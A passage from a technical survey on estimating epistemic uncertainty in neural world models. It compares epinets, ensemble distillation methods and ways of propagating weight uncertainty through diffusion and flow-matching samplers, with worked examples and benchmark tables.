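This protection has a drawback. If a second wet road with the same features gets 0.4z from the prior network, the learnable part cannot cancel both and settles near −0.6z. That leaves a standard deviation of 0.2 on roads the model knows well. The prior network also reacts to any visual difference, so a new billboard may raise the uncertainty as much as ice does. The prior network can't help if the epinet receives only the latent state of a model that has already lost the difference. An epinet that receives only latent features also can't be expected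 to detect the drift that Berger and colleagues found in Dreamer-type models, where wrong rollouts move back towards familiar latent states.

The prior scale α is as hard to choose as the last layer's prior precision λ, because familiar data barely constrain either. On the Neural Testbed, Osband and colleagues found that too small or too large a scale worsened the joint loss, and they adjusted it for the amount of data and noise. On ImageNet, a scale of 1 worked without tuning, but performance fell quickly at much larger values. A larger index dimension improved the joint loss in both settings. All these checks used test data similar to the training data.

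### A sketch for a latent world model

As of October 2026, no published work appears to have added an epinet to a billion-parameter world model. Zidan and colleagues describe ensemble disagreement as the usual proxy for epistemic uncertainty in planning. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) comes closer to using an epistemic index. It samples several predictions of the next latent state from a generative model, using different random noise for each, and takes their variance as the uncertainty. But that noise also represents chance, so if a van may turn either way, the samples will disagree however much data the model was trained on. An epinet keeps epistemic uncertainty separate from chance by representing it with its own variable, the index z.

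The following steps illustrate a design that has not been tested. They assume a frozen model that has 4,096 features in its last hidden layer and predicts a mean and a noise variance for each of 1,000 latent components.

1. **Choose the inputs.** Feed the epinet the last hidden layer, which already combines the latent state and the action. Give the prior network the camera image as well, or activations from an early layer, to reduce the risk of feature collapse.
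2. **Choose what to add to.** Add the epinet's output to the predicted mean of each latent component, and leave the noise variance alone. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) uses this arrangement for regression, with the epinet responsible for the epistemic spread and a separate output for the noise. If the latent state consists of categories, add the output to their scores before the softmax.
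3. **Set the size.** With 30 index components and 50 hidden units, the learnable part has about 1.7 million weights, or 0.17 per cent of the model.
4. **Train on shifted targets.** For component j of example i, replace the target s′_ij with s′_ij + √v_ij · (c_ij · z), where v_ij is the model's own noise variance. Use many transitions from the original training data, and stop when the loss on held-out transitions rises.
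5. **Draw index samples.** With 50 values of z, the estimated standard deviation has a relative error of about 10 per cent. This takes about 85 million multiplications, less than a tenth of one pass through the model. The 1,000 samples of the ImageNet experiment would take nearly two passes.
6. **Set the scale on smaller models.** Train independent ensembles at several smaller sizes, choose α so that the epinet's variance matches theirs on deliberately unfamiliar scenes, and check whether the best α changes with size.

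Step 5 needs no sampling if the learnable part computes a matrix G(x) from x alone and multiplies it by z, and the prior network has the same form. The variance of each component is then the sum of the squares in its column of the combined matrix. This is faster, but it makes every prediction's uncertainty Gaussian.

The compute savings in step 5 apply only to the first predicted step. Each z stands for one version of the dynamics, so a rollout should keep the same z throughout. After one step, the versions have reached different latent states, so the large model must run separately for each. With ten values of z, a 50-step rollout takes 491 passes through the large model, compared with 50 for a single z and 500 for an ensemble of ten. The epinet still avoids training and storing nine more large models, but it would do little to speed up a planner that compares hundreds of long rollouts every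 second.

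## Distilling an ensemble into a single network

Distillation, unlike epinets and last-layer posteriors, requires an ensemble. The developer trains the ensemble once, then trains a single network, the student, to reproduce the predictions of the ensemble's members, the teachers. Each later prediction takes one pass through the student. How much epistemic uncertainty the student retains depends on which outputs it is trained to reproduce and on which inputs.

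### What averaging destroys

Ordinary distillation trains the student to match the teachers' average prediction p̄ by minimising KL(p̄ ‖ p_student). Suppose one teacher gives a van a 90 per cent chance of turning left and a 10 per cent chance of turning right, and another gives the reverse. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 0.693 nats. Each teacher's entropy is 0.325 nats, so the mutual information is 0.368 nats. If both teachers had predicted (0.5, 0.5), the average would be the same but the mutual information would be zero. The student gets the same target in both cases, so it cannot learn the difference.

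For continuous outputs, *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) explains that a student that predicts a single normal distribution widens it to cover all the teachers' predictions, so their disagreement appears as noise. For the three stopping distances on ice, the student would report the ensemble's whole variance of about 150 square metres as noise, although almost all of it is epistemic. A safety check that uses the total variance would still be cautious, but a developer would wrongly conclude that more icy drives could not reduce the variance.

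Calibration scores do not show that a student has lost the ensemble's disagreement. In *Uncertainty-Aware Retinal Vessel Segmentation via Ensemble Distillation*, Fadugba, Manescu and colleagues (2025) trained a student on the average of five networks that mark blood vessels in eye images. On the larger of their two datasets, the student's calibration error was 0.0065, against 0.0068 for the ensemble. They call the student a reliable way to estimate uncertainty, but it predicts only the average, so it cannot show how much the five networks disagreed.

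### Predicting a distribution over predictions

*Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019) trains a student to output a distribution over the teachers' predictions. For a classifier this is a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive number α_c per class. The average prediction is α_c/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of the α_c, and a larger α₀ means less spread around that average. With two classes, α = (50, 50) and α = (1, 1) both give an average of (0.5, 0.5), but the standard deviation of the first class's probability is 0.05 for (50, 50) and 0.29 for (1, 1).

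If π_mc is the probability that teacher m gives to class c, the loss for one input is

−ln Γ(α₀) + Σ_c ln Γ(α_c) − (1/M) Σ_m Σ_c (α_c − 1) ln π_mc,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. This is the negative log-likelihood of the teachers' predictions under the student's distribution. The student's epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information, computed over predictions drawn from the Dirichlet.

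Even the best-fitting Dirichlet can understate the teachers' disagreement, because it cannot put all its probability on two separate points. For the two teachers above, the loss is lowest at about α = (0.65, 0.65), which gives a mutual information of 0.26 nats, or 71 per cent of the true value.

The teachers can also be posterior samples. *Generalized Bayesian Posterior Expectation Distillation for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) applies the same loss to about 100,000 sampled models. These are too many to store, so the student is trained while the sampler runs.

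The loss is hard to minimise, especially with many classes. *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales, 2021) therefore computes an approximate Dirichlet for each input from the teachers' predictions, then trains the student to match it.

### One head per teacher

Tran and colleagues proposed Hydra in 2020. Its student has one shared body and a separate linear head for each teacher. The loss is the sum of the differences between each teacher and its own head, averaged over inputs:

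Σ_m KL(p_m ‖ p_student,m).

Hydra's linear heads stay distinct because each has a different target, but like other heads on a shared trunk, they all use the same features.

### One latent factor per teacher

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model*, treat each teacher as a random draw from

f(x) = μ(x) + Φ(x) · z,

where z is a vector of q standard Gaussian numbers and the student outputs μ(x) and Φ(x). This is an epistemic neural network with z as its index, and its epistemic variance is |Φ(x)|². On ice, the three networks that predict 20, 35 and 50 metres correspond to μ = 35, Φ = 12.2 and z = −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The same three values of z reproduce their predictions on asphalt, with μ = 12 and Φ = 0.08. Each teacher keeps one z for all inputs, so the student also represents how errors on different inputs go together. A Dirichlet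 student treats each input separately and loses this.

Nobody knows the z of each teacher in advance, so training alternates between two steps:

1. Given the current student, compute the likely values of each teacher's z. This has a closed-form solution.
2. Given those values, update μ, Φ and the error variance σ_f² by gradient descent on the average of ½ log σ_f² + (f_m(x) − μ(x) − Φ(x) · z_m)²/(2σ_f²).

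Maximum likelihood reproduces the teachers' variance around their own mean. With four teachers, that variance is on average a quarter too small, so the student needs the S/(S − 1) correction described earlier.

Park, Lee and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10, using four teachers and much smaller students. The AUROC columns show how well mutual information separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

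| Model | Log-loss, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four teachers | 0.154 | 0.940 | 0.860 | 0.940 |
| Four separate small students | 0.238 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.796 |
| Hydra | 0.266 | 0.718 | 0.664 | 0.671 |
| Dirichlet student, proxy targets | 0.286 | 0.843 | 0.843 | 0.846 |
| Latent-factor student | 0.225 | 0.936 | 0.836 | 0.829 |

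The latent-factor student almost matched the teachers on house numbers but fell well short on Tiny ImageNet. Some of that shortfall comes from the smaller network, since four separate small students also did worse than the teachers. Hydra did worst on unfamiliar images, although each of its heads copies one teacher. Park, Lee and colleagues attribute this to a bias that arises when training estimates the heads as fixed values instead of averaging over them.

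They also tested scaling, using 50 teachers on regression problems. On Boston house prices, the teachers' 95 per cent intervals covered 96.1 per cent of outcomes, compared with 92.4 per cent for the latent-factor student and 90.0 per cent for Hydra. These intervals include noise, which can hide part of a loss of epistemic variance.

### Predicting probability intervals

Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification*, give each class an interval that runs from the lowest to the highest probability any teacher assigns to it. The student outputs three things: a single prediction p*, the width Δ_c of each interval, and a number β that fixes where p* lies within the intervals. The loss is

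−Σ_c p*_c log p̂*_c + Σ_c (Δ_c − Δ̂_c)² + (β − β̂)²,

where hats mark the student's outputs. Epistemic uncertainty is the highest entropy of any prediction that fits within the intervals, minus the lowest.

In the van example, both intervals run from 0.1 to 0.9, and the epistemic uncertainty is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats, the same as the mutual information. The two measures usually differ. If a third teacher predicts (0.5, 0.5), the mutual information falls to 0.245 nats, but the intervals and the uncertainty computed from them stay the same. Adding teachers can widen the intervals but never narrow them, so the scale of the interval-based uncertainty depends on the number of teachers.

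With five teachers of the same size as the student, the interval student's AUROC on house numbers was 0.936, compared with 0.900 for the teachers and 0.909 for a Dirichlet student. With networks pretrained on other images, the AUROC was 0.967 for the interval student, 0.895 for the teachers and 0.868 for the Dirichlet student. The student's accuracy was 1 to 2 percentage points below the teachers'.

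The student beat its teachers at detecting unfamiliar images, which is surprising because a student that copied their disagreement exactly would only match them. However, Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues scored the teachers by mutual information and the student by its range of entropies, so the comparison changed both the network and the uncertainty measure. The result supports using the student to detect unfamiliar images, but it is little evidence of how much of the teachers' uncertainty the student kept. The method has also been practical only with few classes. With 100 or 1,000 classes, most probabilities are close to zero, which Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues expect could destabilise training.

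### Inputs missing from the transfer set

All of these losses compare the student with its teachers only on a chosen set of inputs, the transfer set. If this set contains only summer roads, the student learns that the teachers differ by about 0.08 metres. On ice they differ by about 12 metres, but the student is not trained on those predictions. Its uncertainty on ice depends on how it generalises, and with feature collapse it will be small. An ensemble is useful because its members can disagree on inputs that nobody anticipated, and distillation does not guarantee that the student's uncertainty will be high on those inputs.

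Park, Lee and colleagues prove that if the functions involved change smoothly, the student's error at a new input is at most its error at the nearest transfer input plus a constant times the distance between them. The constant is unknown for a real network, and two images can have similar pixel values even when one shows ice and the other wet asphalt.

The teachers' training data are a convenient transfer set, but the teachers may agree unusually closely on them because they have all fitted the same outcomes. Park, Lee and colleagues trained the teachers on one half of the Boston data and compared distilling on each half. Distilling on the half the teachers had not seen lowered the student's prediction error from 3.23 to 2.88. Blending pairs of examples to create new inputs made the results worse.

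Transfer inputs do not need recorded outcomes, because the teachers supply the targets. A developer can therefore add simulated ice, damaged camera images or actions that no driver would take to the transfer set, but these additions cover only the situations the developer thought of.

The image experiments by Park, Lee and colleagues and by Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues tested unfamiliar inputs, but AUROC measures only how the uncertainties are ranked. Fadugba and colleagues did not test unfamiliar inputs. A stricter check would leave one kind of scene, such as ice, out of both the teachers' training data and the transfer set, then compute the variance ratio between student and teachers on those scenes.

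### Small models that estimate a large model's uncertainty

Language-model developers often use a small draft model to propose several tokens at a time, which a large model then checks in a single pass. Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, trained such drafts to estimate the large model's epistemic uncertainty. Let q_k be the prediction of draft k, q_mix the drafts' average and p_T the average prediction of the large model's posterior. Their estimate is

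(1/K) Σ_k KL(q_k ‖ p_T) = JSD(q₁, …, q_K) + KL(q_mix ‖ p_T).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures the disagreement among the drafts. The last term is the gap between the drafts and the large model, and another distilled network replaces p_T. The estimate equals the true epistemic uncertainty if the drafts behave like samples from the large model's posterior. Otherwise, the gap can also reflect the drafts' own weaknesses.

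The large model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion weights, and the drafts had 3 billion. To produce the targets, Park, Yeom and colleagues made three copies of the large model, added low-rank random noise to their weights, and measured how much the copies disagreed on each token, instead of training separate models. All the data came from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, so the experiment did not test unfamiliar inputs.

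Each draft is trained to match noisy versions of the large model. The best solution is the average of these versions, so drafts trained on the same data tend to become identical. Training them on different parts of the data counteracts this. The 2 × 3 design uses six drafts. According to the main text, they form three pairs that each imitate one noisy version, but according to the appendix, they form two groups of three, each trained on a different part of the data.

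The six trained drafts had a root-mean-square error of 0.204 against the targets and a rank correlation of 0.917. For untrained drafts, the error was 0.327 and the correlation was 0.878. Training improved the scale of the estimates more than their order. Even untrained drafts ranked tokens well, probably because some tokens are difficult for every model. A single trained draft, run six times with random noise in its weights, had an error of 0.215, so training six separate drafts reduced the error only slightly.

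Untrained drafts detected wrong answers about as well as trained ones, with an AUROC of 0.785 against 0.784. A method that perturbs the large model itself reached 0.782. But the trained drafts had a lower calibration error (0.058 against 0.076).

The compute saving depends on whether the large model's own pass is counted. Six drafts with 3 billion weights each take 0.75 times as much compute as three passes through the large model, or 1.08 times as much when the large model's own pass is included. Six drafts with 1 billion weights each reduce that total to 0.58 times, with an AUROC of 0.778.

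This is evidence that small models can imitate the effect of a chosen amount of noise in a large one. To find out what a billion-weight world model has not learned, a developer would need distillation targets from separately trained models, at least at smaller sizes.

### When the saving repays the training

Distillation still requires training the teachers once, so it is not an option when the developer cannot do several full training runs. In Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues' tests on one GPU, training five teachers took about 18 hours. Training the student, which needs the teachers' predictions for every batch, took about another 18 hours. Predicting 10,000 images took 11.1 seconds with the ensemble and 2.3 seconds with the student, a saving of 0.88 milliseconds per image. At that rate, the student would have to process roughly 70 million images to save as much time as its training took.

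After about 75 million predictions, the student has saved as much computation as its own training used. After about 148 million, it has also made up for the teachers' training. The lower figure is the relevant one when choosing between the student and the ensemble, since both need the teachers. A car that makes one prediction at each of 60 control steps per second would reach it after two weeks of continuous driving, while a planner that makes 1,000 predictions per step would reach it in 21 minutes.

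As a rough rule, training a larger model on one example takes about as much compute as three forward passes. If the student is the same size as each of its five teachers and trains once on each transfer example, each example takes eight passes, three for the student and five for the teachers. Each later prediction saves four passes, so the compute saved equals the compute spent on distillation after twice as many predictions as there were transfer examples. An agent that retrains its world model as it explores needs a new student each time and may replace each one before it reaches that point.

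### Distilling a dynamics model

*Regression Prior Networks* extends distribution distillation to teachers that each output a mean and a precision, as the networks in a probabilistic dynamics ensemble can. It also describes a student that outputs a mixture with one normal distribution per teacher, the continuous counterpart of Hydra. A developer could apply this to a latent world model as follows:

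1. Train five probabilistic networks on recorded transitions.
2. Build a transfer set from recorded states, random actions, and the state–action pairs that a planner proposes.
3. Record each teacher's mean μ_m and noise variance v_m for every latent component.
4. Train the student's outputs μ̂_m and v̂_m to minimise ½ [log(v̂_m/v_m) + (v_m + (μ_m − μ̂_m)²)/v̂_m − 1], summed over teachers and components.
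5. Report the variance of the five μ̂_m as epistemic and the average v̂_m as noise.

With 1,000 latent components, the student has 10,000 outputs. If its output layer takes 4,096 features as input, that layer has about 41 million weights, or about 4 per cent of a billion-weight model.

For this task, the latent-factor student needs a separate Φ for each output component. Park, Lee and colleagues use the same Φ(x) for all outputs in their multi-output version, so the ratio between two outputs' uncertainties is the same for every input. But when the car drives onto ice, the uncertainty about its speed should rise much more than the uncertainty about the colour of the sky.

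Kin8nm, a dataset from a simulated robot arm with eight joints, is the closest thing to a dynamics task in their experiments. The student predicted the distance from the arm's tip to a target with an error of 0.083, against 0.079 for the teachers. Its 95 per cent intervals covered 97.6 per cent of outcomes, against 96.1 per cent for the teachers. The task has one output and no time steps, so it does not test how a student behaves when its predictions become its next inputs.

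If each head follows its own trajectory, long rollouts remove most of the compute saving at prediction time, as they do with an epinet. The saving then has to come from making the student smaller than its teachers.

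## Carrying weight uncertainty through a diffusion or flow-matching sampler

Most of the methods so far estimate uncertainty for a single pass through a network. World models that generate images or video often use a diffusion or flow-matching sampler, which turns random noise into a prediction by running the same network many times, often dozens. An error in the weights affects every run, so an estimator has to add up its effects over all the steps. If it treats those effects as independent from step to step, the reported uncertainty shrinks as the sampler takes more steps.

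### From noise to a sample

Flow matching trains a network to move noise towards data. Training pairs a data example x₁ with a noise vector x₀ of the same size and mixes them at a random time t between 0 and 1:

x_t = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁.

The network u_θ(x_t, t) learns to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀ with squared error. To generate a sample, the sampler starts from new noise and follows the predicted velocity in T steps:

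x_{i+1} = x_i + (1/T) · u_θ(x_i, i/T).

This is Euler's method for solving a differential equation, and more steps follow the true path more closely.

Diffusion models add noise to the data in many small steps and train a network to predict that noise. The sampler reverses these steps, removing a little of the predicted noise each time. The original sampler, DDPM, also adds fresh noise after each step, while deterministic samplers such as DDIM add none. In a world model, the network also receives the past frames and the action, which stay the same while the sampler runs.

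### What different noise seeds show

Sampling one trained model with different noise seeds shows the range of outcomes that model predicts. For the van at the junction, about half the seeds end with a left turn and half with a right turn, as they should. On ice, a model trained on summer drives might predict a stopping distance of 20 metres with a noise level of 0.5 metres. A thousand seeds would all give distances close to 20 metres, even if other weights that fit the summer data equally well predict 35 or 50 metres.

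Gupta, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, split the variance of one DDPM step into an aleatoric part, which comes from the fresh noise, and an epistemic part, which comes from the variance of the predicted noise across weight settings. They measure the epistemic part of a finished sample by how much the sample would vary with the weights if all the noise were held fixed.

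This quantity can overestimate epistemic uncertainty when the outcome has several modes. Suppose two weight settings both predict left and right turns with equal probability, but assign slightly different noise vectors to each turn. A noise vector near the boundary can produce a left turn under one setting and a right turn under the other, so its output varies widely across weights even though the two models agree on the probabilities.

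### Generating with several weight settings

The most direct estimator runs the whole sampler with each of several weight settings and compares the results. Methods of this kind differ mainly in where the settings come from.

Berry, Brando and Meger proposed an ensemble for large diffusion models in 2024. They froze most of a pretrained model and trained the remaining part several times, so the ensemble needs much less compute and storage. On ImageNet, the ensemble's uncertainty was higher for classes with few training images. As with any shared-trunk ensemble, differences between the members cannot reflect information that the frozen part has lost.

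Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Moment Propagation*, describe a version of this estimator for flow matching. All M members follow one path until almost the end, and each then predicts one velocity. If D_ij is the squared distance between the velocities of members i and j, the score is

−(1/M) Σ_i ln[(1/M) Σ_j exp(−D_ij)].

It is zero if all members agree and cannot exceed ln M, which is 2.77 for 16 members. Squared distances add up over all the outputs, so large outputs reach this ceiling easily. If two members' predictions differ by only 0.01 in each of a million numbers, D_ij is 100. Branching near the end saves computation but misses any disagreement that would have built up earlier on the path.

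Chan, Molina and Metzler, also in 2024, trained a hypernetwork that turns a random vector into the weights of a diffusion model. The user draws M weight settings and generates N samples with each. As in a probabilistic ensemble, the variance of the M sample means estimates epistemic uncertainty. They tested this on X-ray reconstruction and temperature forecasting, and reported accuracy similar to that of ensembles of separately trained models.

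The method needs M · N · T passes through the diffusion model, so ten weight settings, 100 seeds and 50 steps take 50,000 passes. Using few seeds also biases the estimate of epistemic uncertainty upward. If left and right are coded as −1 and +1 and every weight setting predicts both equally often, averages over ten independent seeds still have a variance of 0.1 across weight settings, which could be mistaken for real disagreement between them. A hypernetwork for a billion-weight model is hard to build. If its last hidden layer had 100 units and it produced all the weights at once, its output layer would have 100 billion weights.

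Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, avoid extra training by drawing the settings from a last-layer Laplace posterior:

1. Generate an image from a noise vector with the trained weights.
2. Draw M settings of the last layer, and generate one more image with each from the same noise.
3. Pass all the images through a feature extractor, a network that summarises image content.
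4. Report the entropy of the resulting feature distribution. For a Gaussian this is ½ Σ_d ln(v_d + σ²) plus a constant, where v_d is the variance of feature d and σ² is a small noise term.

Comparing features matters because shifting a street scene by a few pixels can change many pixel values while leaving the scene nearly identical. *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* reports that comparing pixels gave uninformative uncertainty estimates, while comparing features identified poor images significantly better than earlier uncertainty methods did. *Flow Matching with Uncertainty Quantification and Guidance* (2026) adapts the method to flow matching and uses features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. These features describe what is in a scene, but may barely change when an obstacle is 3 metres away instead of 2. Generating images with M extra weight settings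 also takes M extra sampler runs, unless the developer shortens them.

### Propagating a variance instead

Kou, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *BayesDiff*, generate one sample and compute its variance along the way. They put a Laplace posterior on the last layer of the noise-predicting network, which gives each predicted pixel a variance at every step. In flow-matching notation, with u_i for the velocity at step i, the variance of each pixel then follows

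Var(x_{i+1}) = Var(x_i) + (2/T) · Cov(x_i, u_i) + (1/T²) · Var(u_i).

To estimate the covariance in the middle term, the method draws about ten random states from a Gaussian with the current mean and variance and runs the trained network on each. Doing this at every step would take about eleven network evaluations per step instead of one. A faster variant computes the uncertainty at only some of the steps, so sampling takes at most twice as long as usual.

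Kou and colleagues score a whole image by summing its pixel variances. They report that filtering by this score removes images with cluttered backgrounds from the output of generators including Stable Diffusion. In a test on 96 images, the faster variant kept the most uncertain images at the top of the ranking. These results don't show whether the variance has the right size, because filtering requires only a good ranking.

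### One weight draw or a new one at every step

A one-dimensional example shows that it does not. Suppose the velocity is an unknown θ, the same at every state and step, with posterior variance s². The sampler starts at x₀ and takes T steps.

If one draw of θ applies to the whole path, the steps add up to

x_T = x₀ + T · (θ/T) = x₀ + θ,

which has variance s² for any number of steps. If each step uses a new draw θ_i, then x_T = x₀ + (1/T) Σ_i θ_i. The variance is now T · s²/T² = s²/T, because independent errors partly cancel. At 100 steps, the reported standard deviation is a tenth of the correct one.

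The earlier check compared a predicted 3-metre gap with a 2-metre limit and refused the action because σ was 0.6. If 100 independent draws reduce σ to 0.06, the interval runs from 2.88 to 3.12 metres and the check accepts the action.

A network uses the same weights at every solver step, even though their correct values are uncertain. Weights that make the car slide too far in one step will probably do so in the next, so it is right to use a single draw for all steps. BayesDiff's formula includes a covariance term, but its Monte Carlo estimate misses this effect because it measures only how the trained network's velocity changes with the state. In the example, the velocity does not depend on the state, so the estimate is zero. The true covariance between the state and the next velocity after i steps is i · s²/T, because the same θ affects both.

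*Uncertainty-Calibrated Diffusion for Reliable 3D Molecular Graph Generation* (2026) similarly treats weight uncertainty as extra Gaussian noise added to the network's output at each step. If that noise is independent across steps, it also partly cancels.

### The collapse theorem

Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues prove that this happens for general networks. They assume that the velocity changes by at most L times the change in the state, and that the variance of the predicted velocity, summed over all D output numbers, never exceeds a constant V. BayesDiff's total variance at the end of the path is then at most

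e^{2L} · V / T,

so it goes to zero as T grows. Propagating BayesDiff's full covariance between outputs, instead of each output's variance, does not prevent this. Samplers that add noise at each step have the same problem with the epistemic part, but the injected noise keeps the total away from zero. A user who looks only at the total could therefore miss that the epistemic part has almost vanished.

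They checked the theorem on a small flow-matching model of a two-dimensional distribution with two peaks. As a reference, they computed the covariance of 4,000 paths that started from the same noise vector, each keeping its own draw of the last-layer weights throughout. At 100 steps, BayesDiff's variance was 1/46 of the reference variance. As they increased the number of steps from 10 to 400, BayesDiff's variance halved with every doubling, while the reference barely changed.

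The factor was 1/46 rather than 1/100 because the steps contributed unequally, and it equals 1/T only when they contribute equally. When contributions are unequal, the amount of variance lost depends on the path, so multiplying BayesDiff's variance by T would not reliably recover the lost variance.

### Random weights from all layers

Gupta and colleagues address a different weakness of BayesDiff, its restriction to the last layer. Their method, FLARE, uses a random subset of all the weights:

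1. Pick m weights uniformly at random across the network.
2. Compute the curvature matrix H for those weights, add a small damping term λ, and invert it.
3. Generate a sample, and at every step compute the gradients J of the predicted noise with respect to the chosen weights.
4. Update the covariance of the state with Σ ← a² Σ + b² J(H + λI)⁻¹Jᵀ, where a and b are known constants of the sampler at that step.
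5. Report the sum of the final variances.

The computation grows with m, the number of outputs and the number of steps. Gupta and colleagues tested the method on short artificial time series with networks of at most 72,496 weights. For the chirps, which are waves whose frequency rises over time, they used 4,412 weights. They kept the quarter or half of the generated samples with the lowest uncertainty, then trained a classifier to tell these from real data. The table gives the share of the classifier's advantage over guessing that the filtering removed. A negative value means filtering made the samples easier to recognise as fake.

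| Data | BayesDiff | Last layer only | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sine waves | 13% | 47% | 93% |
| Chirps | 42% | 59% | 74% |
| Damped waves | 10% | −19% | 85% |

The paper's text gives the last figure as 76 per cent, not 85, but even 76 would be far higher than the others. The advantage over the last-layer version suggests that uncertainty in earlier layers helps find bad samples, at least in very small networks.

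They also prove that the error from using a random subset falls as 1/√m. The theorem assumes the model has at least as many weights as the training set has output values. The chirp data have 640,000 values (8,000 sequences of 80), almost nine times the number of weights, so the theorem does not cover this experiment.

FLARE's update omits the covariance between the state and the weights, and the two groups disagree about whether this matters. Gupta and colleagues estimated the missing term by simulation and found that it changed the score by less than 0.01 per cent on average. But in the one-dimensional example with 600 steps, the number used in their time-series models, the term accounts for 599/600 of the variance. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues prove that their own method collapses like BayesDiff if they set the term to zero.

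The theoretical argument for dropping the term is weak. Gupta and colleagues show that it vanishes as the posterior narrows, but at the same rate as the variance they keep, so its share of the total need not fall. The term may have looked negligible in their measurement because FLARE inflates the variance it keeps. FLARE multiplies the existing variance by a² at every step but leaves out how the network reacts to a changed state, which would normally pull paths back together. With the standard cosine noise schedule and 600 steps, this multiplies the variance from the first step by about 150,000, and almost any other term would look negligible beside it. Running FLARE with different numbers of steps and comparing it with fixed weight draws would settle the question, but neither group reports such a test. Until then, FLARE's scores are better suited to ranking samples than to setting intervals.

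### Carrying the covariance with the weights

Coherent moment propagation, or CoMP, keeps track of three quantities along the path: the mean m of the state, its covariance P, and the covariance C between the state and the uncertain weights. Let Σ be the posterior covariance of the weights. At each step, A describes how a small change in the current state affects the next state, and B does the same for a small change in the weights:

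A = I + (1/T) · ∂u/∂x and B = (1/T) · ∂u/∂θ.

The updates are

m ← m + (1/T) · u(m, t),

P ← A P Aᵀ + A C Bᵀ + B Cᵀ Aᵀ + B Σ Bᵀ,

C ← A C + B Σ.

The update of P uses the old value of C. In the one-dimensional example, A is 1 and B is 1/T. The table shows the updates for T = 4 and s² = 1.

| After step | C | Variance with C | Variance without C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
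| 3 | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The upper limit on the total variance is now e^{2L} · V, with no division by T. The variance could still be wrong even if this limit stays constant, so the comparison with the reference matters more. In the two-dimensional test, CoMP recovered the reference variance to within 1 per cent.

Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues built two versions. CoMP-EKF, named after the extended Kalman filter, computes ∂u/∂x exactly with one backward pass per output dimension. CoMP-UKF, named after the unscented Kalman filter, instead runs the network on 2D + 1 states placed around the mean, which captures some of the curvature that a linear approximation misses. Both need a linear last layer to compute B efficiently.

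### Widening the last layer

Propagating a last-layer posterior correctly does not reduce feature collapse. To reduce it, Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues append extra features to the last layer's input and give them trained weights of zero. The predictions do not change, but the posterior includes uncertainty about the added weights. With the same prior and data, this cannot lower the variance of the predicted velocity, because the plain last layer is the special case in which the added weights are fixed at zero.

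In the earlier two-feature example, the trunk gave an icy road the same features as 100 summer scenes, (1, 0), so its variance was only 0.01. Suppose the model also has an activation that is 0 on all the summer roads and 1 on ice. If the developer appends it to the features, the icy scene becomes (1, 0, 1) and, with λ = σ = 1, its variance rises to 1.01. The added variance of 1 still comes from the prior. Appending the activation needs no retraining, but it works only if some earlier part of the network still separates the two scenes.

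π0.5 is a general-purpose robot policy with 7.2 GB of weights. Appending averages of the image and language features it had already computed raised the number of last-layer features from 1,024 to 7,168 and the size of the posterior from 4 to 206 MB.

To test the effect, they gave the robot specific, ordinary and vague versions of the same ten instructions while keeping the images fixed. With the plain last layer, uncertainty was nearly constant for all the estimators. With the widened one, it rose as the instructions became vaguer, except for the pairwise-distance score, which stayed at its maximum of ln M. But they had fitted the posterior partly on robot runs with the specific wording, so the vaguer instructions were also less familiar. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether uncertainty rose because of ambiguity or new phrasing.

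### Tests on robot policies

The policies in these tests generate a short sequence of robot actions from noise. They are not world models, because they do not predict what will happen next. Their outputs are small enough to compare with thousands of posterior draws, so they are still a useful test of the samplers.

On three tasks from the robomimic benchmark, each policy generated 16 actions in 50 steps. The reference used 6,000 draws of the plain last layer. BayesDiff recovered only 6 to 23 per cent of the reference variance, so its standard deviation was between a quarter and a half of the reference value. Both versions of CoMP came within 0.2 per cent of the reference. Since the reference used the same last-layer posterior, this shows that CoMP propagates that posterior accurately, but the comparison did not test uncertainty in earlier layers.

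The collapse also changed how situations ranked by uncertainty. For each task, Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues took the ten situations that the reference ranked most uncertain and the ten it ranked least uncertain. BayesDiff placed at most 40 per cent of them in the right group, and which ones it got right changed with the number of steps. CoMP placed 77 to 93 per cent correctly.

They then used each score to predict failures during a task, flagging a run when its score exceeded a threshold set on 20 successful runs. Accuracy in the table is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged, so 0.5 is chance. The second benchmark is LIBERO-90, where π0.5 attempted nine tasks outside its fine-tuning data. The last column gives the computing time per decision on LIBERO-90.

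| Estimator | Robomimic, plain layer | Robomimic, widened | LIBERO-90, plain layer | LIBERO-90, widened | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BayesDiff | 0.652 | 0.740 | 0.633 | 0.664 | 0.91 |
| Pairwise distances between members | 0.752 | 0.775 | 0.591 | 0.605 | 0.53 |
| Several weight draws, same noise | 0.738 | 0.727 | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.94 |
| CoMP-EKF | 0.739 | 0.760 | 0.685 | 0.679 | 2.13 |
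| CoMP-UKF | 0.770 | 0.773 | 0.783 | 0.794 | 1.85 |

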